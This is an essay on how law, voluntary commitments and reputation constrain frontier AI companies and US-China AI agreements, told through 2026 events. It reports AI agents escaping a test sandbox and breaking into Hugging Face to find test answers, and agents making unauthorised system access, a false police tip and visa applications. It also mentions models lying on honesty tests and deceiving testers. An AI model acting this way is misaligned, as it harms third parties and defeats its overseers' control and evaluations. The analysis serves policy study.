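The companies that build the most advanced AI models write most of their own safety rules, as the chemical industry did after Bhopal. They publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and describe what they will do if a model has them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised world leaders they would follow these frameworks. Critics have since accused them of breaking the first American law on the subject, abandoning their promises and losing control of models during tests.

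### California's law

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company that ignores its own framework owes up to $1 million per violation, according to the penalty clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Legislators reduced the proposed maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

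OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required extra safeguards in case such a model deceived or sabotaged its developers. Within weeks, in the first public accusation, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

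In September, the Midas Project made an accusation that was easier to check. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with the new law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. But the safety reports on its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

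OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, and said the new document explained how its existing practices fitted the law. But the older framework does not cover loss of control. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of the law is not neutral. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which outsiders could not check.

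California does not appear to have penalised any company under SB 53. In November it sued OpenAI over the July incident described below, but the complaint's title cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead.

Even a successful case under SB 53 would barely hurt OpenAI. The law does not define exactly what counts as one violation, but if California proved one for each of the four dangers in each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking new investment in late September, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Complying could easily cost more. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had annual revenue of close to $20 billion early in 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies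 are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. A safety delay that lost Anthropic 1 per cent of one month's sales would therefore cost it about $17 million.

The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary policy when SB 53 passed. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it. Gallagher says this framework defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to any particular safeguard. A company can comply fully with a framework that requires little, like the orchestra that Downs and colleagues imagined switching to easier music.

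### Promises that companies broke or withdrew

Companies seem to have faced even milder consequences for breaking voluntary promises. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. It said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

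Google promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model much more capable. In February 2026, Google released a version of its Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the old ones applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. There is no sign that either company lost customers or investors over these releases.

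Studies that score companies on their promises have found many gaps. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 per cent. The researchers relied on public information, so some low scores may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises.

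KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This limits the damage to each company's reputation, because a customer who objects to what one company did will struggle to find an equally capable rival that has kept its word.

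Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism because it had promised the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development if a model reached a certain level of danger before the company had suitable safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had given in. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

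Kaplan's argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it has some merit. If one company pauses and the others don't, the main effect may be to put less careful developers in the lead. Anthropic also announced the change openly, so it did not deceive anyone who was relying on the promise at the time. But the promise was meant to hold when pausing would be expensive, so outsiders now have good reason to trust the next such promise less. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

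The most prominent public reaction came nine months later, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment and accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of well-known scientists, a group whose good opinion Anthropic has long sought. It is too early to tell whether the statement has deterred any investors or recruits.

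### The White House accord

Six companies made new promises on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. Each company that develops advanced models agreed to monitor them for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

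The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. They have the same reason to watch one another as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But the operators' institute had inspectors and the backing of a powerful regulator, while the accord has no inspectors of its own and no stated penalty. Its main audience is Trump, who can cause trouble for a company that embarrasses him but has also resisted new safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

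Within two weeks, the administration went further, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Neither act did much harm, but Anthropic had only recently discovered them in its records, months after they happened. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all such incidents immediately and help anyone affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes this as the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on these developers. Late disclosure therefore had political consequences, though the whole industry shared them.

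### The escape of July 2026

The most serious incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. In July 2026, the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible, and it has since deactivated the prototype involved, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

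In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the models attacked another company, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped. If so, OpenAI chose to take the risk, though nobody has suggested that it wanted the attack. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

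SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED, the reporting rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Yet the attack provoked a much stronger political reaction than the alleged breaches of SB 53. The missing risk tiers had no obvious victim, whereas Hugging Face could describe publicly what had happened to it, and any organisation with a computer network could imagine being attacked too.

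Several governments were already investigating AI companies, so not every action against OpenAI in 2026 was a response to the July incident.

| Action | Date in 2026 | Main concern | Response to the July incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit | 1 June | ChatGPT's effect on its users | No |
| Letter from 15 states | 3 August | The Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| Alabama's subpoena | 24 August | The Hugging Face attack | Yes |
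| Senators' call for new liability | 30 September | Attacks by AI agents, other misuse | Partly |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Confirmed in October | Consumer protection | Unclear |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | The attack and OpenAI's testing | Yes |

Florida sued more than six weeks before the attack became public. It accuses OpenAI of concealing the dangers of ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General's Office lists mass shootings, suicides and addiction among the results. The 15 states wrote directly about Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's Office complains of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", and the states urged OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show they were safe. Republicans led that effort and Alabama's investigation, while California's attorney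 general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so the anger came from both parties.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry it began over the summer. It is less clear whether this inquiry is a response to broken safety rules or promises, because CBS News reported that the commission had asked for documents on safeguards and privacy as well as safety incidents. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to the design of its models, so it could matter more than any fine under SB 53.

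California's case against OpenAI goes furthest. Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in late September and complains that it received little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI stop the dangerous practices. OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading developers had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

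OpenAI has a point, because by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one incident. But California had a reason to start with OpenAI, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the complaint. The state would create a worse incentive, to hide mistakes, if it pursued only companies that admitted them. When the attack became public, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had ever disclosed such failures, and that nobody outside the other companies knew whether they had had none or had not disclosed them.

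Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Some reformers want strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had been careful. Kahn compares this to the law in many places that makes a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. Under strict liability, victims of an escaped model would not need to prove negligence, but they still could not recover more than the company was worth. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

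### Did OpenAI change its conduct?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve security throughout. It also paused some internal work on Astra after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company said the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

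The pause was short, since OpenAI released Astra in early September. The company might have tightened its security without political pressure, because models that escape can damage its own systems. California alleges that a swarm of agents had already broken into some of those systems. Stricter rules might also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who heads an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could burden smaller competitors more, though he thought they might be necessary anyway.

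AI companies seem to expect a much stronger reaction to a disaster. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately worked through how to handle the public and political backlash if AI caused a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cut off power or water. Axios did not identify its sources. If the report is right, the executives expect the kind of loss that is supposed to deter them, and are preparing to manage it while they keep building more powerful models.

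### Investors, customers and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have no publicly traded shares, so researchers cannot measure their losses as they did for companies that falsified their accounts. The available figures show little sign of damage. Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at nearly twice that value. Investors had clearly not abandoned the company, although it might have hoped for even more without the scandal, and companies do not always get the price they ask for.

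OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", in the words of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The delay may be a real loss, or a sensible way to avoid shareholders' questions during several investigations. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. It also warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

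No published figures show that customers left OpenAI because of the attack, or left Anthropic because it dropped its pause commitment. This fits the evidence from other industries, since neither event harmed many paying customers. Character.AI, which let people talk to AI companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The lawsuits may have contributed, but many AI start-ups fail for ordinary commercial reasons.

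Both leading companies have lost staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". These resignations attracted a lot of attention, but nobody has shown that either company is struggling to hire. They could even make the companies less cautious, because the people most likely to leave over safety are those who would have argued for it internally.

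Staff who stay and object may also suffer for it. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. One of them said OpenAI's complaint was about how he had communicated with an outside group evaluating the company's safety. The three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns, and outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing the messages.

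### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest loss in 2026 came from refusing to drop a restriction. In July 2025, it had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and the company refused on the second day.

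Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, and his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further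 challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude is a direct sanction if Hegseth meant it as punishment. It is a purchasing decision if he only doubted that the military could depend on a supplier that sets its own conditions. The court accepted the security argument, but the ultimatum shows that the dispute was mainly about the restrictions. The contract was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the company could afford to lose it. Losing business from defence contractors may cost it more, though nobody has published a reliable total.

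Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same month that it rejected Hegseth's demand. No powerful customer had insisted on the pause, and competition gave Anthropic a strong reason to abandon it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on military use and could penalise it for refusing. Political pressure can therefore push a company to weaken its safety rules as well as to keep them. Anthropic still kept some access to Washington, and four days after the appeals court ruled against the company, Amodei was at the White House to sign Trump's accord.

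## Could political costs hold states to an agreement on advanced AI?

The accord that Trump signed with American AI companies in September does not bind their Chinese competitors. An American company that slowed down for safety could fall behind a Chinese one, and a careful Chinese company faces the same risk. A limit on dangerous AI would therefore probably need the support of both governments. As of early December 2026, neither had accepted a binding limit.

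### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on it (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)).

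Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

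Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the promise covers "any military decisions" and then says it covers major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

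None of these promises limits how powerful a model either country may build or lets anyone inspect a laboratory. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Reputation as the main penalty

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that no member can shut down another's AI development. A great power would then have little to lose materially by cheating, and its main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. He adds that a good reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and he is not sure they will.

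A country that breaks the cap has a lot to lose if it still needs foreign chips, minerals and customers. But advanced AI might let it make most of what it needs. If it depended on others for only two more years, it would have as little to fear as a government with two years left in office. The countries it has overtaken may also want to buy access to its models, so a boycott would hurt them.

Finke's agreement would also have few impartial judges. If China exceeded the cap, the United States and its allies would be alarmed, but many of them already distrust China, so the breach would create less new opposition than Blandford's theory suggests. If the United States exceeded the cap, its allies would have to choose between punishing the country that defends them and tolerating the breach. Latin American governments faced a similar choice during the Cold War and mostly stayed on Washington's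 side.

Finke expects governments to insist on a right to withdraw. He recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. About 70% of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison require longer notice. A lawful way to leave makes secret cheating harder to excuse, since an honest government could have announced that it was leaving. But a government could prepare quietly, give notice and start training a larger model four months later without clearly breaking the agreement. Other governments might trust it less afterwards, but they would find it harder to justify a penalty.

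### Restraint when both sides fear a race

Reputation would matter less if governments wanted to hold back anyway, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that they should. People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and say it makes a race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, its creators might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. Even if they kept control, they would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

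They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. For example, a government might value the possible outcomes like this:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 3 |

With these values, the government will hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence, and the threat of punishment would add little.

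Suppose instead that the government thinks the dangers are exaggerated and values racing alone at 12 rather than 7. It will race whatever it expects the rival to do, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone can no longer restrain it. It would hold back only if it expected a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone and was confident enough that the rival would hold back too.

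Political costs therefore matter most when governments disagree about the danger. But that disagreement also reduces them, because governments that share the violator's doubts have less reason to punish it. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development by early October. American warnings may not convince Beijing of the danger, however, because a slowdown would also help preserve the American lead, which is about seven months according to one estimate cited by Finke.

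Katzke and Futerman also think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This looks doubtful, because companies train their most powerful models in much the same way as their ordinary commercial models, often for the same customers.

### When a secret breach pays

Onni Aarne and James Petrie have tried to calculate how tempting a secret breach would be. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), two powers have agreed to restrict AI. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. The agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and losing the race is worth nothing. Winning is worth *U*, the race has a probability *z* of ending in catastrophe for both, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability *w*. Cheating does not pay if:

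*U* × (1 − *z*) × *w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10 per cent. A government would then cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was at least 74 per cent. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, a chance of about 56 per cent would be enough. This threshold depends heavily on how much governments want to dominate, which nobody can measure.

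This model does not include reputation. It could be added by assuming that a violator who loses the race also forfeits goodwill worth 0.5. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the expected value of cheating would then fall from 1.08 to 0.99, which is just enough to deter it, but the violator suffers the extra loss only if it is defeated. If inspectors discovered the breach sooner and so cut the violator's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the expected value would fall to 0.81 without any reputational loss.

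The model probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, but most governments would surely prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by a machine.

To detect breaches sooner, they propose putting a tamper-resistant processor in every advanced AI chip. The processor could either show outsiders what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work. If it only revealed breaches, both sides would still have powerful chips that they could immediately use for dangerous projects if the agreement collapsed. Blocking forbidden work avoids this, but a government that got around the block would gain a larger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

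Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were genuine. Testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, and a more than 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. A violator that needed thousands of altered chips to train a large model would therefore run a serious risk of being caught. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful finished model out of the system, and these tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

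A violator could also report some chips as lost in transit and send them to a secret data centre. If others found it, they would wonder how many more there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could repair some of the damage by temporarily accepting much more intrusive inspections. South Korea did something similar after its undeclared nuclear experiments, but it had far less to hide than a country with a secret data centre.

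### Threats and brakes

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that restrains both countries. Such pressure would be a direct sanction whose force would not depend on China's reputation.

The supply of advanced chips is the obvious thing to restrict, but the United States is already restricting it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the most advanced chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has strong leverage now but will have less later. It would also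 have to offer to relax some of its controls, since China gains nothing from a deal that leaves them all in place. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them strictly.

A deal won by threats would also need a way to restrain the United States. China has some leverage. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need, then suspended its newest restrictions in a truce that also eased some American measures. Each country can therefore hurt the other, but only by hurting its own companies too, which a government might hesitate to do over a breach it could not prove.

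Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, doubts that the United States and China will ever trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants them to agree in advance on warning signs of catastrophe, such as AI carrying out a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work until their safeguards caught up. Cheating would have to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" to make compliance the better choice.

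Many of these signs, such as a model trying to deceive its testers, would appear first in a company's private records, where outsiders cannot see them as they can see a new data centre. A company or government that would have to stop work after reporting such behaviour has good reason not to look hard for it.

Penalizing a breach is also harder between superpowers. The financial grey list gets much of its force from foreign banks, and the task force has never put the United States or China on it. In AI, the nearest equivalent to those banks might be the few companies, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. They could put heavy pressure on a Chinese violator but could hardly do the same to the United States, which defends most of their home countries and supplies technology the companies need.

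### Accusing Chinese companies of copying

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use it legally on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

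In talks with the Americans that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Even people who knew the facts disagreed about how important it was. Reuters reported in November that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusation does not seem to have driven American customers away. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Some of these companies may have chosen the models before September, and others might have bought more without the accusation. But the chairs recommended banning the models from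 federal contract work, which would have been less urgent if customers were already leaving.

Those customers had little reason to leave, because distillation harms the companies whose models are copied but gives everyone else a cheaper product. Many of the Chinese models are also free to download, so customers can run them on their own computers and depend less on the developer's honesty. This fits the evidence from other industries that firms lose little business when they harm outsiders.

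The diplomatic effect was also small. Sixteen days after the accusation, Trump welcomed Xi to the White House, where they agreed on the incident channel. Something similar had happened in the spring. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an "industrial" scale before Trump went to Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Both governments cared more about a stable relationship than about settling the dispute.

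Washington was accusing its main rival of doing something that helped it compete and that no treaty forbade, so other countries could easily treat the matter as a commercial quarrel. They might react very differently to proof that a government was secretly training a model that could kill millions of people. But if the proof came only from American agencies, China could again dismiss it as an attempt to protect American companies. The United States could just as easily dismiss a Chinese accusation.

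### Making a breach clear and costly

If a country used twice the computing power allowed under a cap, other governments could point to that figure without having to argue about what its officials had intended. Wagman's warning signs may track the danger more closely, but people could disagree about whether a model's attempts to deceive its testers had become more sophisticated. Finke thinks governments deciding when to relax a limit would care more about the test's accuracy than about how easy it was to verify. When they are deciding whom to punish, ease of verification should probably matter more, because an audience has to agree that a breach took place. The warning signs could instead trigger an inspection, which would imply no guilt.

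The cap would need regular revision because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would let developers build stronger models without exceeding it. A country could then gain a large lead while obeying the rules, and its rivals would have no breach to complain about. Fixed review dates would help, since without them a government that asked to lower the cap could seem to be trying to hold back rivals that were catching up.

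The evidence also has to come from someone other than the accuser. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which each AI chip carries two security processors, one made by each rival bloc. The chip shuts down if the two disagree, so neither bloc has to trust the other's work. Human inspectors would still need to look for unregistered data centres. An AI agreement could let the inspectors themselves publish a finding whenever a country exceeded the cap or refused a visit, to avoid the leniency that the nuclear agency's board showed South Korea and Egypt.

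Governments could also agree in advance on a penalty that no country could veto, like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. For AI, the first penalty might be to stop exporting advanced chips to the violator until it let inspectors in. This would not hurt a country that made all its own chips, so a second penalty would have to affect something else it imported.

A penalty could be built into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie consider software that expires unless all the main powers regularly approve an update. A country that broke the rules would not get approval, and its chips would stop working. However, a country that had secretly removed this control from its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to approve their updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group of countries extend the old software, but then a violator with enough allies could escape the penalty.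 A fast automatic penalty also does more damage if the evidence is wrong, so it makes sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be more useful if either government could report an accident without being punished for it. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a model and it began attacking foreign networks. If Beijing warned the Americans at once, they could protect themselves, but American officials might use the warning to justify tighter chip controls. Each government could promise not to impose new restrictions over an accident if the other reported it within a day, handed over the technical records and helped to stop the attack. A government that hid an accident would face the full penalty.

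That promise should not cover a training run above the cap. A model can escape because an engineer made a mistake, but nobody accidentally runs thousands of chips for months. A government that confessed to an illegal training run could still earn a smaller penalty by stopping it, deleting the model and letting inspectors confirm both.
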